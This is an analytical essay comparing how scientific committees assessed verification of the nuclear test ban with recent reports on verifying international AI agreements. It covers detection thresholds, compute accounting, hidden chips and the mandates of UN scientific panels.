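Clinton's administration then asked John Shalikashvili, a retired general, to examine the senators' objections and look for grounds to reconsider the treaty. In April 2000 he asked the National Academy of Sciences for help. Its committee examined whether the United States could maintain its nuclear weapons without testing, how well it could monitor other countries, and what those countries could gain from secret tests.

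Bruce Alberts, president of the National Academy of Sciences, wrote in the preface to its report *Technical Issues Related to the Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* (2002) that the study "was not asked to provide an overall 'net assessment'" of whether the treaty served American security. He added that the answer also depended on political questions and on technical ones outside the committee's mandate.

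The Obama White House requested an update in 2009, which a National Research Council committee published as *The Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* (2012). In the summary, the committee wrote that its report "focuses on technical issues" and that these should inform "the policy question" of whether ratification was in the national interest. It also declined to judge how much money the government should spend on the capabilities it discussed.

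Both American committees nonetheless came closer to judging whether verification was adequate than the Group of Scientific Experts in Geneva had. Both assessed the military value of hidden tests, and the second concluded that the United States could respond to the resulting threats equally well with or without the treaty. A senator who accepted these findings and shared Paul Nitze's view that only militarily significant cheating had to be caught in time would have had little left to decide about verification.

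The seismologist Paul Richards sat on the 2002 committee and on a panel that advised its successor. In their history of the early talks, he and Zavales had warned panels against straying into such "ultimately political" questions.

### Members, secrets and reviewers

Alberts appointed the eleven members of the first committee. The Academy's stated criteria were special competence and "appropriate balance". John Holdren, a Harvard professor, chaired it. The members included former directors of the Los Alamos and Sandia weapons laboratories, a weapons designer from Livermore, a retired admiral, and a former president of the Arms Control Association, which supports the treaty.

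The second committee had nine members under the physicist Ellen Williams, with a separate subcommittee of five seismologists. Richard Garwin and Raymond Jeanloz served on both main committees. One of the seismologists, William Walter, had worked on the 1986 stations.

The first committee held all but one of its meetings at the classified level. The second saw the 2010 National Intelligence Estimate on the treaty, a joint assessment by the US intelligence agencies, and wrote a classified report and a public one. In the preface to the National Research Council report, the chair states that the two versions have identical findings and recommendations, apart from a few paraphrases of secret passages. Outsiders could not check this, and the departments that paid for the studies also had to clear them for publication.

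The 2002 committee signed off its draft in December 2000, in time to give Shalikashvili a progress report, but officials and reviewers did not finish clearing it until June 2002. By then a new administration was in office, and it had no intention of asking the Senate to reconsider, according to an introduction to the Arms Control Association's *Technical Issues Related to the Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban*. The second report took about a year to go from peer review to publication.

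Outside experts also reviewed both drafts. The Academies published the reviewers' names but not their comments, and separate monitors checked that the committees had considered every comment carefully. The thirteen reviewers in 2002 included James Schlesinger, a former defense secretary who had argued against the treaty, and John Filson, who had once tried to get Soviet seismograms in Geneva. The reviewers did not see the final text, and nobody asked them to endorse it. Two of the nine reviewers of the 2012 report, John Foster and C. Paul Robinson, later publicly disputed the case for the treaty.

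### How small an explosion the network would detect

Governments designing the treaty's monitoring system hoped it would detect explosions of about one kiloton. Both committees found that it would detect smaller ones, mainly because of regional waves, which are seismic waves that travel through the Earth's crust and upper mantle and usually fade within about 1,200 kilometres. They are harder to interpret than the waves that reach distant stations, but they are stronger at close range. After the Soviet Union broke up, seismologists searched old Central Asian recordings of regional waves and found 26 nuclear explosions at Semipalatinsk, most of them smaller than a kiloton, that Western monitors had missed.

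The figures below are for a completed network in 2002 and for the stations and methods available to the second committee. Every row except the last is for tests that nobody has tried to hide.

| | 2002 report | 2012 report |
|---|---|---|
| Underground, in hard rock, in Europe, Asia and North Africa | about 0.1 kilotons | 0.09 kilotons where waves travel well, 0.22 where they travel poorly |
| Underground, worldwide | 1 kiloton | well below 1 kiloton |
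| In the ocean | 0.001 kilotons | 0.01 kilotons everywhere, below 0.001 in most places |
| Largest underground test that a country could hide | 1 or 2 kilotons | below 1 kiloton in Europe, Asia, North Africa and North America |

The 2002 committee put the underground threshold at the same 0.1 kilotons for North America and at 0.01 kilotons for Russia's Arctic test site at Novaya Zemlya. It put the atmospheric threshold at 0.5 kilotons over the northern continents and one kiloton worldwide. The underground figures depend heavily on the ground around the device. The yield that produces a given signal could be ten times larger in dry, loose sediment and ten times smaller in waterlogged rock.

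The later report is more explicit about probability. Its detection threshold is the yield at which there is a 90 per cent chance that enough stations will detect an explosion to estimate its location. For the stations operating in late 2007, this was magnitude 3.4 across Europe, Asia and North Africa. The committee converted magnitudes into yields with two formulas:

Where waves travel well: *m* = 4.45 + log *Y*

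Where they travel poorly: *m* = 4.05 + log *Y*

A magnitude of 3.4 therefore corresponds to a yield of 0.09 kilotons in one case and 0.22 in the other. In 1959 the American delegation had used a constant of 3.65, which gives about 0.56 kilotons for the same magnitude.

A government planning a secret test would want a low chance of detection, so in chapter 4 of its report the National Research Council committee also calculated the yield at which that chance falls to 10 per cent. In the same regions, this corresponds to about magnitude 3.0, or 0.035 kilotons where seismic waves travel well and 0.09 kilotons where they travel poorly. Reducing the chance of detection from 90 to 10 per cent requires an explosion about 2.5 times smaller.

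Even then, the risk of detection grows with each test, and the chance of hiding all three in a series of three is only 73 per cent. Countries have usually needed several tests to develop a new weapon, but the committee accepted that a government might learn something valuable from just one, for example by checking a repair to a warhead or trying out a first simple bomb.

Detecting an event does not prove it was nuclear. A small nuclear explosion in solid rock looks the same on a seismograph as a chemical explosion fired all at once. Unless radioactive gas leaks out, proof could require an on-site inspection. The 2012 committee thought inspectors would be very likely to find evidence of a test above about 0.1 kilotons, provided they knew where to look and nobody obstructed them.

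### How large a test a country could hide

Both committees took two methods of evasion seriously, decoupling and setting off the device near a large mining explosion. They considered the second method weaker. Mine operators usually fire many small charges in sequence, which shakes the ground less than a single blast, so an ordinary mine explosion could hide a nuclear explosion only about a tenth its size. A single blast large enough to hide more would be unusual and attract attention.

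Decoupling was harder to assess because there had been few experiments. In 1966 an American test of 0.38 kilotons in a salt cavity produced a signal about 70 times weaker than normal. Ten years later the Soviet Union fired 8 to 10 kilotons in a cavity that was too small for full decoupling. The signal was only about 15 times weaker than normal, and stations as far away as Canada picked it up. Nobody had tried the method with a nuclear device in hard rock.

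In 2002, a National Academy of Sciences committee assessed how large a nuclear test a country could hide by decoupling, which means muffling the signal by setting off the explosion in a large underground cavity. If the monitoring network can detect 0.1 kilotons and decoupling weakens the signal by a factor of 70, a country could hide up to 7 kilotons. The committee rejected that figure as implausible and settled on 1 or 2 kilotons. It listed ten conditions that a secret tester would have to meet, such as finding suitable rock in a remote place, digging the cavity unnoticed, predicting the yield, containing the radioactive gas and keeping everyone involved quiet. A one-kiloton test in salt would need a cavity with a radius of about 25 metres, about a kilometre underground.

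The step from 7 kilotons to 1 or 2 rests on expert judgement. The committee did not attach probabilities to the ten conditions, and it acknowledged that monitoring specialists had found it hard to agree on a maximum. Its argument is strong against claims that a country could hide 20 or even 50 kilotons, because such explosions would be detectable even with perfect decoupling, but it is weaker against a critic who thinks Russia could hide 4 or 5.

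The 2012 committee had little new evidence on decoupling, but it had better monitoring data. Most of the treaty's seismic stations were running by then, and the network for detecting radioactive particles and gases had grown from almost nothing to near completion. The committee concluded that, across most of the northern hemisphere's continents, a tester would have to stay below one kiloton to keep the chance of detection to 10 per cent, even with full decoupling. For the world as a whole, it thought tests of up to a few kilotons could still credibly be hidden.

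It also found that some tests would escape any remote monitoring. In a hydronuclear test, the nuclear reaction releases less energy than the chemical explosive that sets it off, and a strong underground container could hide the test completely. Without access to the Russian and Chinese test sites, the committee could not rule out that such tests were taking place there.

### Objections and replies

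The Congressional Research Service's *Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty* summarises the main disagreement. Opponents see many opportunities for evasion and think secret tests could put the United States at a serious disadvantage. Supporters reply that any such tests would be too small to affect the strategic balance.

The 2012 committee largely agreed with the supporters on military value. It judged that Russia and China would need several multi-kiloton tests to develop new types of strategic weapon, and that the United States would probably detect those tests. Smaller tests could help the two countries modernise their arsenals, and they might build new battlefield weapons without testing. But the committee argued that the United States already had, or could make, weapons to match.

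That reply answers whether America would need to resume testing, but not whether Washington should accept a ban that Russia might secretly break. That decision also depends on how allies would react and how much a government minds being cheated.

Some critics also worry that the treaty does not define a nuclear explosion. Russia has historically applied the term "hydronuclear" to tests with yields equivalent to up to 100 kilograms of explosive, while the American limit was 2 kilograms. The State Department replied in 2011 that all the nuclear powers had understood the treaty to ban any nuclear yield. However, monitors cannot detect tests this small, so they cannot confirm that every country is keeping to that understanding.

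The dispute over inspections is even less technical. Sceptics asked whether the treaty's executive council would ever reach the 30 votes needed to approve one. The 2002 committee's "opinion" was that the council would do so if the evidence against a "state of concern" was strong, but that approval to inspect a major power could be difficult to get. It added that other countries would probably treat a refusal as an admission of guilt. These are political forecasts, and seismologists and weapons designers have no special skill in making them.

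The treaty's opponents also doubted that the United States could keep its own weapons reliable without testing. Both committees thought it could, but the second said this depended on money, skilled staff and national commitment. The Union of Concerned Scientists summarised that committee's conclusion as "no technical reason to resume nuclear testing". This omits the committee's caveat that a technical need could arise if the country had to develop a type of weapon it had never tested, in which case it could withdraw from the treaty.

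Eleven days after the second report came out, the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, hosted a discussion with three critics. The published version, *The Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty* (Robinson, Foster and Scheber 2012), covers strategic questions as well as technical ones. In *International Monitoring System as a Nuclear Test Verification Tool*, Heritage's Spring and Dodge (2013) argued that supporters had warned nobody would build the monitoring system unless the Senate ratified the treaty, yet 314 facilities were by then finished or under construction. This was a fair point about the network, but it does not apply to on-site inspections, which will become available only when the treaty enters into force.

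### No second vote

The National Academies intended the 2012 report to inform a future Senate debate. President Obama had promised in April 2009 to pursue ratification (Medalia, 2015, *Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty*), but he never brought the treaty to a second vote, and the United States still has not ratified it. The technical case for the treaty became stronger between 1999 and 2012 on the points senators had raised, but this was apparently not enough to win over the opponents whose votes the treaty needed.

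The argument about small hidden tests has since resumed over a specific accusation. In October 2025 President Trump announced that he had ordered nuclear weapons testing "on an equal basis" with other countries. The following February, Thomas DiNanno, a US under secretary of state, told the Conference on Disarmament that China had carried out a nuclear test on 22 June 2020 and used decoupling to hide its activities. Another American official said a station in Kazakhstan had recorded an explosion of magnitude 2.75 at China's Lop Nor test site. China denied the accusation. The test ban treaty's organisation said the station had recorded two very small events twelve seconds apart, and that the data were not enough to establish their cause.

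By the 2002 committee's conversion, magnitude 2.75 corresponds to about 20 tons for an explosion packed tightly in hard rock. If decoupling had weakened the signal by a factor of 10 to 30, as it typically did in trials with chemical explosives, the yield would have been 200 to 600 tons. Both committees thought an experienced nuclear power might be able to hide a test of that size. The treaty lets inspectors visit a site in such cases, but only after it enters into force.

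## Assessments of whether AI agreements can be verified

Unlike the seismologists, researchers who study how to verify an AI treaty have to assume its rules first, because governments have not agreed what it would forbid. In June 2025 the UN Secretary-General's Scientific Advisory Board published a brief on verification, and by the end of November researchers at universities and institutes had published three much longer reports. All of them concluded that states could one day check at least some of each other's promises about AI, although several people had contributed to more than one of them.

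These assessments all focus mainly on compute, the computing power used to train and run AI models. Data and algorithms are easy to copy without leaving much trace, but training a frontier model takes thousands of specialised chips, which fill large buildings and draw a lot of electricity.

### The UN brief and its options

The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* examines how one party could confirm another's claims, such as how much compute a developer used or whether it ran the safety tests it had promised. It does not assume a particular treaty. The paper has four pages of text and two of references. The Board is separate from the UN's 40-member scientific panel on AI.

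The Board accepted that nobody can yet explain the inner workings of a frontier model well enough for others to verify them. It therefore looked at what outsiders could check about how developers train and use models. It thought compute was the most promising place to start, partly because the Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90 per cent of the most advanced AI chips.

The table sets out the options. The last column combines the Board's warnings with weaknesses that follow from how each method works.

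| Option | What it can attest to | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Audits by people | Whether records, tests and procedures match a developer's claims | Auditors need access, and may see only what the developer shows them |
| Software records | What a developer logged, in a form that is hard to alter later | The developer may leave work out of the log |
| Whistleblower protection | Almost anything that staff know about | A small, loyal or frightened team may stay silent |
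| Compute reporting | Who plans to train a large model, and where | The developer may rent chips in a country outside the system |
| Confidential computing | That an agreed program ran on secret data and gave a certain result | A capable state may break the chip's protections |
| Retrofitted power and bandwidth meters | How much energy chips use and how much data they exchange | The meters cannot show what the chips are computing |
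| New chip designs | In principle, any property of a computation | Chips may contain secret back doors, and replacing old ones takes years |
| Jointly secured data centres | The results of tests on secret models and data | The developer may bring a different model from the one it really uses |

Some AI chips already support confidential computing. Suppose one country wants to test another's model, but the owner will not reveal the model and the tester will not reveal the questions. Both sides first read and approve a short program. Each then encrypts its data so that only this program, running on a particular chip, can read it. The chip runs the test and signs the result with a secret key, so both sides can confirm which program produced it. A government that extracts the key can sign false results. The Board warned that confidential computing would probably not keep secrets safe from every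 state.

The Board found no consensus on whether hardware mechanisms could work between rival states. The most optimistic experts estimated that reaching production at scale would take two years and tens of millions of dollars, while the most pessimistic thought it impossible. The Board did not report how many experts held each view, or their reasons. A government therefore cannot examine the basis of the disagreement as it could in 1959, when it could compare the American and Soviet seismic formulas and see which readings each side had left out.

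The Board was more confident about compute reporting. A developer would notify its government or an international body before training a very capable model, and the company that owns the data centre would check the notification before granting access to the chips. As an example threshold, it gave training runs of more than 10^26 floating-point operations (FLOP), the individual arithmetic steps in a computation.

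The Board called this approach "feasible" from a technological standpoint and wrote that the political challenges "go beyond the scope of this brief". The claim of feasibility is easy to accept for record-keeping, because cloud companies know who rents their chips and for how long, but it is less convincing for detecting cheating. A developer that owns its data centres would be checking its own notification, and a government that wanted to hide a training run could tell the cloud company to stay quiet. The Board gave no detection threshold, error rate or cost for the scheme. The seismologists had to estimate a detection threshold and a cost before governments could use their work.

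The Board also made non-technical arguments for verification. It wrote that an accepted way to check developers' claims "would reduce the risks of geopolitical tensions" and could help spread AI's benefits more fairly. These are forecasts about how governments would behave, and the Board did not support them with data or past cases. Its web page for the brief, *Verification of Frontier AI Models* (2025), lists "strategies to overcome resistance to verification efforts" in the contents. A government may resist because it fears that inspectors will learn its secrets, and whether to take that risk is a political judgement. The Board discussed this fear openly and did not propose a treaty. But the only question it left out was whether governments would accept verification, and it argued throughout that they should want it.

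### The Oxford report

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative published *Verification for International AI Governance*, by Harack, Trager and colleagues, on 3 July 2025. It has 27 authors, who do not all endorse every claim in it. The report deliberately adopts assumptions that make verification harder. It assumes that developers will be able to train one model across many distant data centres with little loss of efficiency, and that better algorithms might quickly reduce the compute required. It also assumes that armies and intelligence agencies will use AI for secret work, and that a treaty might have to cover that work.

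Harack and colleagues then considered five families of agreement. States could already verify a project that pools their resources, because they would run it together. They could also share knowledge or chips today, if the sender was willing to risk misuse. Rules on what data centres compute can't be verified now, but Harack and colleagues thought they would be verifiable after five years of serious effort. They answered "maybe" for a joint system to detect AI emergencies, and expected only limited verification of AI-enabled weapons. They gave no probability of detection for any of the five.

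Much of their optimism rests on devices outside the AI chip. A new feature inside the chip would take several years to reach a meaningful share of the world's compute. Nobody can check the whole structure of an advanced chip without destroying it, so a rival could never be sure it had no back door. A device on a network cable can be much simpler, so older factories could make it and both sides could examine it.

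Such a device would use a cryptographic commitment, a short string of characters calculated from the data passing through the cable. Inspectors would keep the string but not the data. Later the developer would bring the data to a jointly secured data centre. If the same calculation gave the same string, the data would be genuine. An agreed program would then check whether the data showed a forbidden activity and release only the answer.

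Harack and colleagues thought governments might build and install off-chip devices after as little as several months of focused work. That estimate fits poorly with their acknowledgment that many questions remain about the difficulty, cost and time of using the network version at scale.

They left the main political choices to governments, including how certain a state must be that others are complying and what it would give up for more certainty. But they did recommend that states prepare by funding research, tracking AI chips and the machines that make them, and keeping AI facilities away from secret military sites. In *AI Verification* (Harack, 2026), a later article for the website Lawfare, the lead author argues for verification as infrastructure for "prosperity, governance, and peace".

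### The RAND working paper

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) has a narrower scope. It covers only AI work that uses thousands of advanced chips for several months, and assumes that the inspected state is determined to hide its violations. It draws on 18 interviews with experts. RAND, the think tank behind the decoupling theory, employs three of the five authors and released the study in July 2025 as a working paper, before formal peer review.

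They divided verification into four tasks. Inspectors have to confirm that developers did the work they declared, that this work followed the rules, that known data centres did no other large-scale work, and that nobody has hidden data centres. A cheat will choose the task at which inspectors are weakest, so the overall chance of catching a violation is roughly the chance at that task. If inspectors had a 95 per cent chance of catching violations in known data centres but only a 30 per cent chance of finding hidden ones, their overall chance would be about 30 per cent.

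Baker and colleagues found six largely separate ways, which they called layers, to do all four tasks. One uses security features inside AI chips, and two use devices outside the chips, either network taps or sensors that measure quantities such as power. The other three rely on whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. A government could start on those three fairly quickly, but nobody knows how well they would work. The technical layers "will likely be circumventable" until researchers make substantial progress. Nobody has yet built or tested most of the six-layer design.

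The framework adapts one that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) uses for nuclear inspections. *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) has since compared the agency's tools, one by one, with the needs of AI governance.

Baker and colleagues did not choose which rules a treaty should contain. They observed that proving a model had used fewer than a certain number of operations does not by itself show that anyone is safer. They recommended research funding, pilot projects and attempts to break the proposed systems, and warned that verification could leak secrets and concentrate power.

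### The treaty proposal

In November 2025, four researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit, published a complete draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). They want the United States and China to lead a coalition that would stop anyone from building AI much smarter than humans, possibly for decades.

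Their draft would ban training runs above 10^24 operations and require approval and monitoring for those above 10^22. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, took about 4 × 10^24 operations to train, so developers had already exceeded the proposed limit. Nobody could keep more than 16 H100 chips, or their equivalent, outside a monitored site. The H100 is a widely used Nvidia chip, and 16 of them cost about $500,000 in 2025. The draft would also restrict research that could lead to superintelligence or make the treaty harder to verify.

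Scher and colleagues believe the treaty would be "technically sufficient" if governments adopted it today. They expect the treaty to face secret state projects inside the coalition and developers in countries outside it, and admit that it is hard to predict how well verification would work against either.

They argue openly for a halt, which they say even a 10 per cent chance of human extinction would justify. They accept that a halt would mean forgoing useful AI, impose costs on industry and create some opportunities for authoritarian abuse. But they think the present race carries a greater risk of authoritarianism, because it could leave very few people in control of a superintelligence. A government could accept their technical claims and still reject the treaty because it weighed these dangers differently.

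| | Agreement assumed | Adversary assumed | Main finding | Policy recommended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UN Scientific Advisory Board | None in particular | Includes rival states | Compute reporting is feasible; no consensus on hardware | Favours verification, names no treaty |
| Harack and colleagues | Five families | Security-minded states, with training spread over many sites | Data-centre rules verifiable after five years of serious effort | Research and preparation |
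| Baker and colleagues | Rules on models, data and code in large-scale AI | A state determined to conceal violations | Six layers possible, but the technical ones need more research | Research, pilots and safeguards |
| Scher and colleagues | A ban on training above 10^24 operations | Secret state projects and countries outside the treaty | Technically sufficient if adopted now | A halt, possibly for decades |

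### One circle of experts

The UN Scientific Advisory Board named fifteen people who took part in the roundtable behind its brief. Five of them also co-wrote at least one of the three reports: Mauricio Baker, Miles Brundage, Ben Harack, Aaron Scher and Robert Trager. Brundage co-wrote the Oxford report and the RAND paper, and Scher co-wrote the Oxford report and the treaty proposal.

The Board's brief credited the Oxford initiative with developing the licensing idea that goes with compute reporting, and cited a draft of the Oxford report on the purposes of verification and on jointly secured data centres. The final Oxford report came out three weeks after the brief. The two documents agree on these points largely because the brief drew on the Oxford work. The UN's telecommunications agency, the ITU, then cited the brief in *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (ITU, 2025), which calls verification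 "essential" for turning voluntary AI principles into credible action.

This overlap does not make the findings wrong. Few people work on the subject, and any competent panel would want to hear from them. They also disagree about policy, as the treaty proposal shows. But on the technical options, governments should treat the four documents as closer to one body of expert opinion than to four. The findings that deserve the most trust are those that weaken the authors' own case, such as the number of methods that are not ready.

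None of the three reports lists an author affiliated with a Chinese institution, although the treaty proposal would make China one of the treaty's two leaders. In 1959 American and Soviet scientists challenged each other's figures face to face, often to suit their governments. Scientists from rival countries did not have to agree on the AI estimates.

### What declared data centres would reveal about a training limit

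Much depends on the rule an agreement sets, and proposed limits on training compute differ widely. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compared eight sets of proposals, four of which set an outright limit. The strictest limit was 10^24 operations and the loosest was 10^27, a thousand times higher.

The compute that goes into a training run is

*C* = *N* × *s* × *u* × *t*,

where *N* is the number of chips, *s* the top speed of each, *u* the share of that speed which training achieves, and *t* the time. An H100 can do about 10^15 operations a second. If training achieves 40 per cent of this, one chip does about 3.5 × 10^19 operations a day, and a run of 10^24 takes about 29,000 chip-days. The table applies the same assumption to groups of different sizes.

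| H100 chips | Time to reach 10^24 | Time to reach 10^26 | Time to reach 10^27 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 5 years | 500 years | 5,000 years |
| 1,000 | 29 days | 8 years | 79 years |
| 10,000 | 3 days | 9½ months | 8 years |
| 100,000 | 7 hours | 29 days | 9½ months |

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes compute accounting, which inspectors could use in known data centres. Inspectors would count the chips and install cameras to prevent anyone from removing them. The operator would keep a register of every job. Inspectors would rerun a sample of these jobs in a data centre that both sides trusted and compare the results. The operator would pass if the unexplained chip-hours were too few to complete a forbidden run.

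Suppose an operator declares 20,000 chips and accounts for 95 per cent of their time over 90 days. The remaining 5 per cent is 90,000 chip-days, enough for three runs at the 10^24 limit. To rule out one such run, the operator would have to account for more than 98 per cent. If the limit were 10^26, the whole data centre could not reach it in 90 days. A treaty with a lower limit therefore needs much more precise accounting, and a panel cannot call compute accounting reliable without knowing the limit.

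If 5 per cent of the jobs in the register are false, 90 independent random checks have a 99 per cent chance of finding at least one. But an operator could write jobs that reproduce correctly and still misrepresent what the chips did. Baker and colleagues list detecting such fakes as an open research problem. Power meters matter because inspectors also need to know how much work the chips could have done in the time.

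Scher and Thiergart thought another method especially promising. Inspectors would divide the chips into groups of, say, 128, with fast connections inside each group and very slow ones to the outside. The slow connections could carry a model's answers to users, but not the large updates that chips exchange when they train a model together. Inspectors would need access to the building but not to anyone's code.

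This would not be enough to enforce the strictest limit, because a group of 128 H100s working alone would reach 10^24 operations in about seven and a half months, though it would take some 62 years to reach 10^26. Inspectors enforcing the MIRI draft would still have to find out what each group was doing.

Scher and Thiergart concluded that states could probably verify many agreements even at short notice if they accepted inspectors. Most of the methods they reviewed still needed years of research, so they suggested physical access as a substitute. This shifts much of the difficulty from engineers to governments, which would have to agree to let inspectors in.

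### What hidden chips could do

All these checks apply only to chips that inspectors know about. Koopmanschap and Barten, of the non-profit Existential Risk Observatory, examined in July 2026 how well anyone could find the others. Public data let researchers trace 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million advanced AI chips to a company. Of the remaining 4.5 million, 1.12 million were attributed to China and the rest to smaller companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten thought investigators could trace many of these too, which would leave about a million unaccounted for.

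One per cent of a million chips is 10,000, enough to break the strictest limit in three days. Knowing who owns a chip also does not reveal where it is. Epoch AI, the research group that compiled the figures, had identified the buildings for only 15 per cent of the chips, though it had looked only for large sites.

Satellites can find a big data centre by its cooling equipment. A site with 10,000 H100s uses about 10 megawatts and needs large chillers or cooling towers that look out of place on such a small building. A site with 1,000 chips can use the kind of chiller that hospitals and supermarkets have, and one with 100 chips fits into a 12-metre container with ordinary air-conditioning.

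One researcher's computer program for spotting data centres in satellite images found every site above 10 megawatts in its sample but missed all four smaller ones, which used between 0.5 and 3.2 megawatts. Worldwide, there may be 335 to 1,325 data centres above 10 megawatts and 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 megawatts. The test was very small, and its detection rate does not show how many other buildings the program would wrongly flag. Electricity records can also point to the wrong buildings, since smelters, chip factories and cryptocurrency mines use a lot of power day and night too.

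Koopmanschap and Barten concluded that outsiders could detect most sites of 10,000 chips or more if nobody tried to hide them. If a government tried to hide sites, they could not rule out hidden ones of 10,000 to 100,000 chips, although the larger ones would be hard to conceal. This conclusion is the strongest sceptical reply to the 2025 reports, because by the RAND paper's reasoning the search for hidden chips would determine how well the whole system worked.

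The 10,000-chip figure relies on the one satellite study, and intelligence agencies may do better. The two researchers also made a rather generous assumption about known data centres, that states could solve the problem of control there because inspectors could, in the worst case, shut a building down. They took this assumption and their division of the problem from Scher and colleagues, so their study is only partly independent.

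Supporters of verification reply that inspectors should track chips rather than search for buildings. Only three companies make the high-speed memory that AI chips use, and only one makes the machines that print the most advanced circuits. Inspectors could record each new chip at the factory and follow it to a monitored site. If this worked, the stock of hidden chips could not grow after the treaty began. Finding existing chips would still require intelligence work, purchase records, whistleblowers and inspections at short notice. Scher and colleagues would not rely on voluntary declarations, because each side would assume the other was hiding something.

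Better algorithms would make even a small hidden stock of chips more dangerous. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the operations needed to reach a given level of ability fall to a third every year. After three years, a developer would need only one twenty-seventh as many. Training a model that once took 10^24 operations would then take about 67 days on 16 H100s, a number the draft treaty lets anyone keep without monitoring. This is the main reason the treaty also restricts research. Inspectors would have to interview scientists and protect whistleblowers to find out what perhaps tens of thousands of people were working on, which is much more intrusive than counting chips.

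### Data centres under the sea

Some people have suggested that a state could hide its chips under water. Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser (2026), in *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?*, examined whether anyone could train a frontier model this way with 100,000 H100s. The sea would cool the chips and their supporting equipment, which would need 150 to 200 megawatts. Existing undersea cables carry more than that, so power would not be the main obstacle.

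Repairs would be much harder inside a sealed capsule on the seabed, where technicians could not replug cables or clean dust from optical fibres as they do on land. When Meta trained one of its Llama 3 models on 16,384 H100 chips, the training had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, or about one every three hours. At the same rate per chip, a cluster of 100,000 would have one about every half hour. A state could install many spare parts and connections, but that would take a lot of money and time.

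Teague and colleagues thought satellites were unlikely to detect the heat from an underwater site except in shallow, calm water. Investigators would have a better chance of finding one during construction, because only about 60 ships in the world lay undersea cables, and perhaps 20 to 30 of them can handle power cables. The three researchers judged an underwater site possible but much less likely than one underground or inside a disguised factory, which is only mildly reassuring because those more practical hiding places remain available. They thank Baker, Harack and Scher for their input, so this study too has close ties to the same group of researchers.

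### New methods and a possible trial

Other recent work deals with data centres that a state has declared. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026), a paper for a leading machine-learning conference, proposes recording all traffic between a data centre's computers and the outside world. Inspectors would watch one connection instead of thousands of chips, and neither side would have to trust a processor that the other might have tampered with, which could ease one of the main difficulties with hardware. But the method supplies only raw evidence, which someone still has to check against the rules, and the paper does not cover hidden chips.

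No one has yet run trials of an AI verification system comparable to the seismologists' worldwide trials. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) suggests exercises in which one team tries to evade the checks. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) proposes a more practical start, using American controls on chip exports. Officials could inspect foreign data centres by video, compare a buyer's stated use of its chips with its line of business, and audit how much compute cloud companies supply to customers.

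These checks would produce the first real data on errors and costs. They would also be easier than verifying a treaty, because a buyer that refused them could lose its supply of chips. American officials would check other countries' data centres without having American ones checked in return.

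## International scientific panels on AI

Governments have set up two international efforts to tell them what scientists know about AI, but have not asked either to assess compliance with a treaty. The International AI Safety Report grew out of Britain's November 2023 summit at Bletchley Park. The UN General Assembly set up the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025. Both study what AI systems can do and what harm they might cause, and are supposed to leave policy to governments. Two older committees, one on radiation and one on climate change, are the usual models for such work.

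### The radiation and climate committees

The UN Scientific Committee on the Effects of Atomic Radiation (UNSCEAR) dates from 1955, when fallout from nuclear tests was alarming the public. The General Assembly asked it to assess the evidence on radiation levels and their effects on health. It now has 31 member states, which send scientists to its meetings.

UNSCEAR estimates how much radiation people receive and how the risk of cancer rises with the dose, but it does not set safety standards. The independent International Commission on Radiological Protection uses such estimates to recommend dose limits. The International Atomic Energy Agency draws on those recommendations for its safety standards, and governments write the laws. Two governments can therefore accept the same estimate of risk and set different limits, just as they can accept the same detection threshold and disagree about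 a treaty. UNSCEAR works slowly, and published its full assessment of the March 2011 Fukushima nuclear accident three years later.

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), founded in 1988, gives governments a larger role in deciding the wording of its reports. Hundreds of scientists write chapters that assess published research, and outside experts and governments comment on the drafts. Government delegates then approve the short Summary for Policymakers line by line, by consensus. Authors attend and can resist wording that contradicts their chapters. Governments accept the chapters as a whole, without negotiating each sentence.

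At an IPCC meeting in Madrid in 1995, delegates argued at length over how to describe the human influence on the climate before settling on the word "discernible". In Berlin in 2014, governments removed charts grouping countries' emissions by national income from a summary. The grouping was a sensitive matter in talks about who should cut most, and the charts stayed in the full report. Line-by-line approval gives governments power over what most readers see, but also makes the findings hard for them to disown later. Approval also takes time. The IPCC completed the synthesis of its fifth assessment in 2014 and that of its sixth in 2023.

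### A mandate that excludes military AI

The IPCC describes its reports as policy-relevant but not prescriptive, meaning they inform decisions without recommending one. The UN General Assembly set the same limit for the AI panel in resolution 79/325, *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025). The panel must synthesise and analyse existing research and publish one summary report a year on the opportunities, risks and impacts of AI. It may add briefs on particular themes. The Assembly gave it no power to demand data from companies or carry out inspections.

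The resolution also limits the panel to the non-military domain. Diplomats broadened this restriction as they negotiated the text. In the second draft, the United Nations' *Terms of Reference and Modalities for the Establishment and Functioning* (2025), the phrase "non-military domain" described only the Global Digital Compact, the 2024 agreement in which governments promised to create the panel. The third draft applied the phrase to the resolution itself. The fourth draft, of July 2025, extended it to the panel's activities, and the Assembly kept that wording.

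A mandate limited to non-military AI would be a serious handicap if governments ever asked the panel about verification. The same chips can train a civilian model or a military one, and a treaty might have to cover both. The panel could study how to monitor commercial data centres, but a government could object if the panel asked whether a country might hide a training run on a military base.

Governments discuss the panel's findings in a separate forum, the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which the same resolution created. It meets for up to two days a year, alternately in Geneva and New York, and companies, researchers and civil society groups also attend. Two co-chairs write a summary of each meeting. The co-chairs of the second Dialogue will consult governments on "common understandings" about priorities, as input to a UN review of the Global Digital Compact in 2027. The Assembly may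 decide at that review whether to continue the panel and the Dialogue.

The United Nations describes the Dialogue as neither a regulatory nor an enforcement body. It also provides a much weaker link to a treaty than the seismologists had in Geneva.

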